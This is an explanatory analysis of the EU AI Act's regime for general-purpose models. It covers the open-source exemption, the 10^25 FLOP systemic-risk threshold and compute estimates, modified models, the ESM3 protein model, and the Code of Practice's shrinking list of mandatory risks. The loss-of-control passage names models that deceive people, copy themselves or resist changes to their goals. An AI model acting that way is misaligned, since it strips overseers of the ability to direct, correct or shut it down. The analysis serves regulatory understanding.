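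A provider that publishes weights under Apache 2.0, with a description of the architecture and a usage guide, still qualifies without disclosing how it trained or tested the model. The European Open Source AI Index, which builds on the paper, rates models by degrees of openness. When Mistral released its Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, the index described it as "lightweight on openness", although the licence passes the Commission's test.

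Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wanted regulators to treat openness as a matter of degree. The law needs a cut-off because a legal duty either applies or does not, but it could have required more for the exemption, such as a public account of the training process. That would have placed little burden on developers and met most of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's objection.

One argument for partly open models is that people find them useful. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own computers. The forum's members know that many "open" releases lack training data and code, but value them anyway for what they can do with them. This supports the Commission's emphasis on the rights to use, modify and distribute, since those are what a small firm needs. It doesn't address the AI Office's other reasons for wanting to know how a model was made.

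### Weights that nobody can recall

If something goes wrong with a closed model, the company running it on its own servers can change it, restrict it or switch it off. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure aimed at getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to recall a model. Once thousands of people have copied an open model's weights, the provider cannot do any of these things to their copies. The owners of Stable Diffusion announced on Hugging Face that they had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the AI Act, but copies already downloaded still work.

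An opponent of the exemption can conclude that open models need more supervision than closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor after release, and that the Code of Practice therefore emphasises pre-release safeguards.

The objection that open releases are irreversible is right about the danger but mostly does not apply to Article 53(2). Below the systemic-risk tier, the Act does not require safety testing of any general-purpose model, open or closed. Without the exemption, the provider of a mid-sized open model would have to write two sets of documents and perhaps appoint a representative, but could still publish the same weights. The objection is better directed at where the tier begins. Openness matters there because the Commission can move a model into the tier after its release, when a closed provider can still add safeguards to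 the model in use but an open provider can only improve the next one.

### How much is the exemption worth?

Defenders of the law can also answer both the open-washing critics and the safety critics by pointing out that the exemption lifts few duties. Orrick counted two documentation duties, and the duty to appoint a representative makes three. Open developers must still summarize their training data, one of the few items that Stanford's researchers, in their 2023 estimate, expected to cost something, so they probably keep one of the more expensive tasks.

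*Apertus 1.5* shows that an open project can produce this documentation. Its developers published a training summary using the Commission's template and a document on transparency and copyright under the Code of Practice, though they do not claim that either is legally sufficient.

Many publishers may believe that releasing a model openly exempts them from all of the Act's obligations. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched all public repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. They examined more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where owners describe their work, and found relevant references to the Act in 1,394 of them (0.033%). They suspect that some publishers are relying on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. An earlier study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable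 licence. A model without a licence cannot qualify for the exemption, even if anyone can download it.

The suspicion is plausible, but the 0.033% is weak evidence for it. Most of those repositories have no duties under Article 53. Many hold data sets or small single-purpose models. Others hold adapted versions of somebody else's model, and the Commission treats whoever adapted it as a new provider only if the adaptation used more than about a third of the original model's training compute. Owners can also comply without mentioning the Act on their card, and the search left out cards in other languages. A count of the large open models that lack a training summary would be better evidence.

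One owner explained on a model card why the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply, citing a threshold of 10^23 FLOP in the Act. The Act has no such threshold, and the figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, where it is only an indication. Getting this wrong has carried a greater risk since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

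## The computing threshold for systemic risk

Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to the systemic-risk tier. That threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP figure, which only helps to determine whether a model is general-purpose.

### Two ways into the tier

Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet the first condition, though people often describe this threshold as the definition of the tier. The Commission does not have to test such a model, because the provider has to prove that the presumption is wrong.

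A model below the compute threshold can also have high-impact capabilities, which Article 51 says should be evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is in the tier as soon as it crosses the threshold or has these capabilities. But the Commission left the choice of tools and benchmarks to later legislation. Until then, it expects notifications only from providers whose models cross the threshold or who have heavily modified a model already in the tier.

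Article 52(1) is broader, since it requires a notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities. A small model that matched the most advanced ones would therefore formally belong in the systemic-risk tier, but its developer would have no official test to confirm this and, on the Commission's reading, no duty to tell anyone.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes clear that the model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The guidelines call for providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 must notify within two weeks, so the deadline can fall before training has finished or even begun. If the estimate is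 lower, the provider must keep counting, because the Commission treats all the provider's later work on the model, including updates after release, as part of the same model.

In the notification, the provider states the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate. According to Recital 112, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to release openly, because the Act's obligations are harder to meet after an open release. If the AI Office hears about an open model during training, it can raise concerns while the developer still has the only copy.

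A provider may argue in its notification that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. It would normally do this by showing that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's size, architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than the provider of one trained with 10^26.

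A provider cannot escape the systemic-risk tier by pointing to safeguards, such as its model's refusal to answer questions about weapons. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the safeguards reduce. Once in the tier, the provider can use the safeguards to meet its duties. This rule is sensible, particularly for open-weight models, whose users may remove the safeguards.

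A provider that objects must still comply with the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. A provider that never notifies risks a fine, and the Commission can put its model in the tier anyway.

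Article 52 is less clear about how a model leaves the tier. The standard for high-impact capabilities keeps rising, so a model that was among the best in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026. But a provider may present its arguments only "with its notification", and the article's procedure for later reassessment covers only models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. If a model entered through the compute presumption, the Act gives its provider no right or procedure to request its removal. The Commission could presumably remove an outdated model itself, since it must publish an up-to-date list of models in the tier and has written in its FAQ that the models in the tier may change over time.

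### Designation and the 10,000 business users

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the types of input and output
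- the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses
- its number of registered end users

The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Under the enacted law, reaching this number does not automatically put a model in the tier, as it would have under the presidency's note of November 2023, because the Commission still has to decide. A provider with 50,000 business customers therefore has no duty to notify if its model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

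The test also suits closed models better than open ones. A company that sells access to a model can count its registered customers, but a developer that publishes weights often cannot count its users, because businesses can download and run the model without registering. More than 10,000 companies could be using an open model without anyone being able to prove it.

The capabilities criterion may become more important as companies build agents. The European Commission says in its guidance on agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. This would let the Commission designate a model that is dangerous because of what it can do by itself, even if its developer trained it with relatively little computing power.

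The duties begin when the provider learns of its designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons, and can ask again six months after any refusal.

### What counts as training compute

The threshold covers all the computation used to make a model more capable before release, and the Commission also counts any computation the provider uses to improve it afterwards. The guidelines let providers choose how to estimate the total, provided that they document their assumptions and that the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

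The difficult questions are about what to include:

| Counts towards the threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating training data that the provider keeps private, including data it discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns |
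| Training the earlier model, if the provider starts from existing weights | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Most of these choices are reasonable. Excluding the compute used for testing, for example, means that a company does not move closer to the strict tier by testing its model more thoroughly. Excluding the compute used to train parent models is harder to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, which can give the small model abilities it would otherwise have needed far more compute to learn. If a company used 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model and 5 × 10^24 to train the small model it released, the released model would be below the 10^25 threshold. The company would have to count the compute the parent used to generate private training data for the small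 model, but not the compute used to train the parent.

There are two standard ways to estimate the total. One multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the average share of that speed they achieved. An example in the guidelines is a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, this comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a developer would reach 10^25 after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or nearly four months with 2,000 chips. The utilisation figure is the weak point, since assuming 25% would halve the estimate.

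The other method needs only the size of the model and of its training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A language model reads text in pieces of words called tokens. To process one token, it performs about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

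Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German article on the threshold. Even if this estimate were 30% too high, training would have used more than two and a half times the threshold.

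The permitted error matters for a model closer to the threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. A model with a reported estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold.

### Sparse models

The guidelines give the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models, like Mixtral, are sparse and use only some of them for each token. The Commission's general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, so counting only the active parameters makes sense for a sparse model.

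Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. It would reach 10^25 FLOP only if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens, over twice the 15.6 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. That is not implausible, since two of the small models in the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens each. With 36 trillion tokens, Mistral Large 4 would be at 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so close to the threshold that the 30% margin would leave it unclear whether the model had crossed it. With 15.6 trillion, it would be at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

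These figures cover only pre-training. The computation used for fine-tuning and for generating any private synthetic data also counts, so the model could cross the threshold with fewer tokens than the formula gives. Outsiders would need to know both amounts to classify the model.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Many companies take another developer's open model and train it further on their own data. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the further training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Treating every such company as a provider would have burdened thousands of small firms.

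For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for the systemic-risk tier. Because compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, a firm would have to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens to use that much. A firm that adapted it with 10 billion tokens of its own documents would use about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/500 of the required amount. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the test, and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

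Firms that do meet it need to document only their modification and the data they used for it. But if the original model was in the tier, the modified one is presumed to be in it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and follow the tier's rules.

The rule has an odd effect: a provider that keeps its training compute secret can lower the limit at which its customers become providers themselves. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the figure uses a third of 10^25 for a model in the tier and a third of 10^23 for any other. Suppose Mistral Large 4 is below the tier and a customer has no idea how many tokens Mistral used. The customer would become a provider after training the model on about 113 billion tokens. If Mistral disclosed that it had used 30 trillion, the limit would rise to 10 trillion.

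The rules also leave a gap just under the threshold. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second firm does not count as its provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The original developer has not crossed the threshold either. Neither would have to notify the Commission unless the Commission set aside its one-third test, which it can do because the test is only indicative.

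A more serious weakness is that the most dangerous modifications may be among those that need the least computing power. Removing a model's safety training takes far less computation than teaching it new abilities, and it can greatly change the model's risk. The Commission justifies the one-third line partly by arguing that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of larger modifications. This implies that the provider can foresee those of smaller ones, so the provider of an open model in the tier should expect people to remove its safeguards and plan for this before release. Nobody has that duty for open models below the tier.

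### Four open-weight models

The table applies the formula to four models, including DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | In the tier by presumption |
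| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | Unknown | Over 10^25 FLOP only above about 34 trillion tokens | Depends on the number of tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below the threshold |
| ESM3, open version | 1.4 billion | 771 billion | 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP | Probably not a general-purpose model |

Meta has until August 2027 to meet the obligations for Llama 3.1 405B. It could also try to persuade the Commission that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, which is plausible for a model from 2024.

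DeepSeek-V3 is a difficult case for the threshold. In DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, although it was trained with less than a tenth as much compute. If these results are right, two models with similar abilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the weaker one has the stricter duties. The Commission could designate DeepSeek-V3 under Annex XIII, or conclude that it had high-impact capabilities when it was released, but either way it would have to justify the decision without relying on the compute threshold.

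### ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins, made by EvolutionaryScale. A user gives the model part of a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape or biological function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version is free to download for research, while the two larger ones, with 7 and 98 billion parameters, are available only through an online service with safety filters.

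Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 belongs in the systemic-risk tier but falls outside it. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that their method treats obstacles such as getting materials and a laboratory as a single step. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

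The legal part of their argument is stronger. Only a general-purpose model can be in the tier, so the Commission cannot designate a narrow model, however dangerous it is. The Act does not specify whether a model that does many different things within biology has "significant generality". The guidelines usually treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 handles protein sequences, not human language. The guidelines also list models built specifically for weather patterns or "physical systems" as examples outside the definition.

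Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the guidelines' criterion. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, about 165 times less. For the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, it gives 4.5 × 10^23, which would match their figure if EvolutionaryScale trained on the same tokens two or three times. The published number therefore probably belongs to the largest version. The open version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, would then be well below the criterion for general-purpose models, regardless of the question of language.

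This does not rule out the paper's conclusion, because the criterion is only indicative. A model that fails it can still be general-purpose in exceptional cases, if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters also count as general if they were trained on a large amount of data, and the open version has 1.4 billion. But the Commission would have to justify departing from two of its own tests.

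The authors also point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, which they take as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. That is probably right, but it does not show that legislators wanted specialised biology models in the tier. The annex helps the Commission decide which general-purpose models belong there, and a chatbot that can also read DNA would fit the example.

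Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

1. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now.
2. It could revise the guidelines to include models that do many tasks within one field.
3. The EU could amend the Act so that a model could be in the tier without being general-purpose.
4. It could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with military uses.

They prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines together. If it designated the model first, EvolutionaryScale could cite the existing guidelines against it in court. The revision also needs care, since a test of generality within one field might cover specialised models that pose little danger. Amending the Act would take years, but it would deal with the problem most directly by letting the Commission act on a model's danger without first having to call it general-purpose.

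Since people have already downloaded the open version, any of these remedies would mainly affect the next model of this kind, which may be more capable.

### Why use compute at all?

The best argument for the threshold is that a provider can tell before training starts whether a model will cross 10^25 floating-point operations, because it has to reserve chips and plan its budget months ahead. Nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been trained, and Recital 111 states that its full capabilities may be understood only after release. A test based only on capabilities would often classify an open model after its developer had published the weights.

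Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. A company that wanted to avoid the tier could make its model perform badly on a benchmark, or choose a benchmark that did not suit the model. To hide a large training run, it would have to explain away chips, electricity and invoices to the AI Office. However, providers still report the compute figure themselves, and the rules on distillation give them some legal room to make a model look smaller.

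The threshold also protects small companies. The European Commission's FAQ, citing the research institute Epoch AI, put the cost of training a model at 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions of euros in 2024, so a university group is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. A small firm can check whether it is below the threshold with one multiplication. But training gets cheaper as chips improve, so a fixed threshold protects fewer firms each year.

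Compute only approximates what a model can do, as the Commission acknowledges. Google objected in 2023 that better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires, and DeepSeek-V3 is evidence of this. Lowering the threshold would not cover specialised models such as ESM3, because they fail the generality test, which comes before the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The Commission can designate an efficient model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. For open models, designation usually comes too late, because a developer below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission before publishing the weights. The compute presumption is therefore most useful for open models, but it misses the efficient ones.

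### Up or down?

When negotiators settled on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, probably only GPT-4 and a few other models had crossed it. By 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at GPT-4's scale. The threshold was supposed to identify the most advanced models, but it had begun to cover many less advanced ones.

The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to adopt delegated acts when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and the FAQ mentions the possibility of adding further thresholds.

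The threshold appears not to have changed by autumn 2026. Article 51, as shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still gives 10^25, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus left the rules on general-purpose models running as planned. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

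It is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets the leading companies use more compute, so a threshold that tracks the most advanced models has to rise.

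If the tier exists to supervise the few models with new and poorly understood abilities, the 10^25 threshold is too low. The legal definition supports this reading of the tier's purpose, because it compares each model with the most advanced models of its time. According to the European Commission's FAQ, this standard moves because society may adapt to more advanced models. People may have found defences against an ability by the time it is common.

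If the tier exists to prevent particular harms, the case for raising the threshold is much weaker. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2027, even if better models exist by then. People may adapt to fake images by learning to distrust them, but there is less reason to expect them to adapt to weapons.

Raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure in the presidency's note of November 2023, would release Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption and almost certainly Mistral Large 4, which would have to be trained on about 340 trillion tokens to cross it. The AI Office would have fewer models to supervise and could concentrate more easily on the strongest. But models between 10^25 and 10^26 could then enter the tier only if the Commission tested or designated them one by one, and it has not yet set the benchmarks for doing so. According to LexisNexis, the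 internal note that prioritised reviewing the threshold also listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. If the Commission raised the threshold before finishing that work, it would lose its only simple test for these models and have no replacement ready.

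## Which catastrophic risks the Code of Practice makes mandatory

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models in the systemic-risk tier to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", but it does not list those risks. Its provisions on model evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity are almost as brief. A company could not tell from the article whether it had to test its model for racial bias, for helping people make nerve gas, or for both.

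Lawmakers left such details to codes of practice, an idea the Commission introduced during the negotiations in November 2023. The code should identify the type and nature of the systemic risks (Article 56) and help establish a "risk taxonomy" that classifies them (Recital 116).

The Code is voluntary, but a provider that signs it promises to assess every risk on that list. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and decide for itself which risks the article covers, though the AI Office would presumably ask about the same ones. According to the first and third drafts, following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance, and providers remained responsible for assessing systemic risks where the Code had no specific measure.

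In a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in official guidelines rather than the Code, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not it signs. The list nevertheless stayed in the Code.

### What Recital 110 covers

Recital 110, in the preamble, is the closest the EU AI Act comes to a list of systemic risks. It includes major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, harm to public health, threats to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also includes risks that international bodies had already identified, such as models that escape human control or copy themselves, easier access to chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful bias, and disinformation.

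The recital therefore mentions nearly every risk that people later argued about, but does not rank them. It also cannot create duties by itself, and the binding definition in Article 3(65) covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, systemic risks similarly "result from particularly high capabilities".

This requirement excludes bias much more easily than weapons risks, because a small model can be as biased as a large one but probably cannot give serious help with a biological weapon.

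### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome to chair the drafting. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Matthias Samwald chaired the risk assessment group, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical safeguards group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group.

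Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part in the drafting process, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft then received 354 responses and the second 336, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs also met representatives of Parliament and the member states, and held separate workshops for providers.

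The chairs did the writing and everyone else commented, although Parliament's negotiators had wanted small companies, civil society and academics to draft the codes.

The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The third followed on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The Act called for a finished Code by 2 May, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

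### From six risks to four

The first draft had six mandatory risks, the second had five, and the third had four. The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, kept the same four.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
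| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory, including disinformation | Mandatory | Mandatory, with a narrow definition | Mandatory, with a wider definition |
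| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Only if foreseeable | Case by case |
| Privacy | Optional | Provider must consider it | Only if foreseeable | Case by case |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Provider must consider it | Only if foreseeable | Case by case |

The chairs' first draft covered any offensive cyber capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, but from December they covered only capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. For weapons, the final text covers accidents as well as attacks, and gives the example of a model that "significantly" lowers the barriers for malicious actors. A model that only repeats information from library books would probably not meet that description.

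Loss of control is the most speculative of the four risks, but it was in every version of the Code. Bengio had warned publicly about it since 2023. The chairs renamed it "loss of human oversight" in the second draft, then changed it back because stakeholders found the original name clearer. The name matters because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as somebody being able to check or stop a hiring tool. The final Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This could happen if, for example, a model deceives people, copies itself, resists changes to its goals or improves AI models on its own. The risk easily meets the requirement in Article 3(65), since only a very capable model could do most of these things.

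The definition of manipulation changed the most. The first draft included large-scale disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". By March, the chairs had narrowed it to targeted distortion of people's behaviour that led them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made and caused significant, large-scale harm. A campaign that convinced millions of people of something false without changing their decisions might not have counted.

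### Why the chairs took discrimination off the list

In their notes on the third draft, the chairs explained that they had revised the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, dealt with them better.

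The explanation about capabilities follows the Act's definition but does not fully explain the change, because the chairs had applied the same criterion in December and still listed discrimination. They argued then that a model could pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. That argument concerns reach, which Article 3(65) also mentions, but the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities. The March list is therefore more consistent with the definition than the December one.

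The argument about other laws is stronger for privacy than for discrimination. The GDPR already binds developers that train models on personal data. For discrimination, the Act's high-risk rules mostly bind the firm that builds a hiring tool, not the developer of the underlying model. Philipp Hacker had argued in 2023 that the model's developer could often correct such a fault most cheaply. On discrimination, the chairs came close to the joint paper's principle of regulating applications.

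The Code's drafters did not want to exclude the other risks permanently. They wrote in their notes that a fixed list could lock in "an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" at a time of high uncertainty.

### The protest

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the Act, complained to its internal market committee in February that the Code's second draft lacked mandatory assessments of fundamental rights and environmental impacts, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025).

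This became a public dispute with the third draft. CDT, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that neither bias nor harm to privacy was on the mandatory list, although the Act explicitly gives both as examples of systemic risks. CAIDP, an advocacy group that belonged to three of the working groups, complained that the chairs had downgraded fundamental rights to "optional". A joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also objected to the treatment of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

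Even if the Code had made such images a mandatory risk, the requirement would have applied only to the few models in the systemic-risk tier, and small image generators far below that tier can produce them. The complaint about images is still understandable, because these harms are severe and already happen.

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen. The signatories included Benifei, Axel Voss and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish presidency. They wrote that the chairs had made the assessment of risks to rights and democracy "entirely voluntary" and that "this was never the intention" of the 2023 deal. Meyer (2025) published the letter in full in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*.

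"Entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration, because the third draft required providers to select any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the chairs had listed rights under the heading "for potential consideration", and their notes described additional risks that providers "may choose" to assess. The lawmakers had good reason to expect that companies would read this as permission not to assess those risks.

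Their main legal argument was that the chairs had confused which models enter the tier with which risks providers must assess. Advanced capabilities decide which models enter, they argued, but the provider of a model in the tier must assess all the model's risks to health, safety, rights and society. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess a broad set of risks. Article 3(65) weakens this argument because it puts the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the definition of systemic risk, not only in the test for models. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, so the chairs could not reasonably conclude that risks to rights never count. The negotiators' account of what they intended is useful evidence, but a court would start from the text.

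Benifei suspected that pressure from the United States played a part, and told Meyer it would be naive to think such concessions could satisfy the Trump administration. The timing partly fits, since the chairs removed discrimination from the mandatory risks weeks after US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris. But the criterion they cited was already in the December 2024 draft, before Trump returned to office. It is unclear from the documents whether political pressure made the chairs apply it more strictly.

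Schaake replied that the letter made strong points about the law's scope and that the chairs would discuss them. Benifei met the AI Office's experts the day he sent the letter and expected improvements.

### How the final Code handles the other risks

The critics got some of what they wanted in the final text. A provider must always include the four specified risks among the systemic risks it identifies. It must also list other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For this list, the provider must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment, illegal images and the concentration of power.

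The provider then tests each risk on the longer list against the Act's definition of systemic risk.

If a provider finds that its model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower, it has to put discrimination on its list of risks, because the Code gives that as an example. The effect could be large and spread through hundreds of recruitment tools. But if much smaller models have the same bias, the provider can conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and end its analysis. That conclusion would be harder to reach for a model that could run a company's whole recruitment process by itself, which smaller models could not do.

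Providers therefore have to examine risks to rights, so these risks are no longer optional in the way critics feared in March. A provider can still dismiss many of them with a single argument, and it makes that judgement itself, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

The lawmakers got more of what they wanted on manipulation. The final definition covers strategically distorting the beliefs as well as the behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and it mentions harm to democratic processes. It clearly includes a model that could run a persuasive campaign to influence an election, but not one that only invents false facts, unless somebody uses that model to manipulate people.

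### Did the list go beyond the Act?

Companies, by contrast, objected that the drafts demanded too much. In January 2025, eight digital industry associations told the Commission that the Code would add requirements from outside the Act. In February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible* (2025). DIGIT reported that Google's Kent Walker criticised the provisions on copyright and third-party testing of models.

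Walker's objection about testing had some basis, because the 2023 deal had dropped outside audits. But his objections and most of the others were about what providers had to do, not which risks they had to assess. Recital 110 supports all four mandatory risks and mentions several others that the Code's list omits, so the list is narrower than the Act. Kaplan nevertheless said in July that the final Code included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

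There is also some independent evidence against the claim that the Code was infeasible. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage judged that big companies could mostly comply with the draft's most intensive requirements, though he had other concerns about it.

Kaplan also said that the Code created "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". Hugging Face, another supporter of open models, was less hostile. In its comments on systemic risks, it called the first draft an important step towards transparency, accountability and safe deployment.

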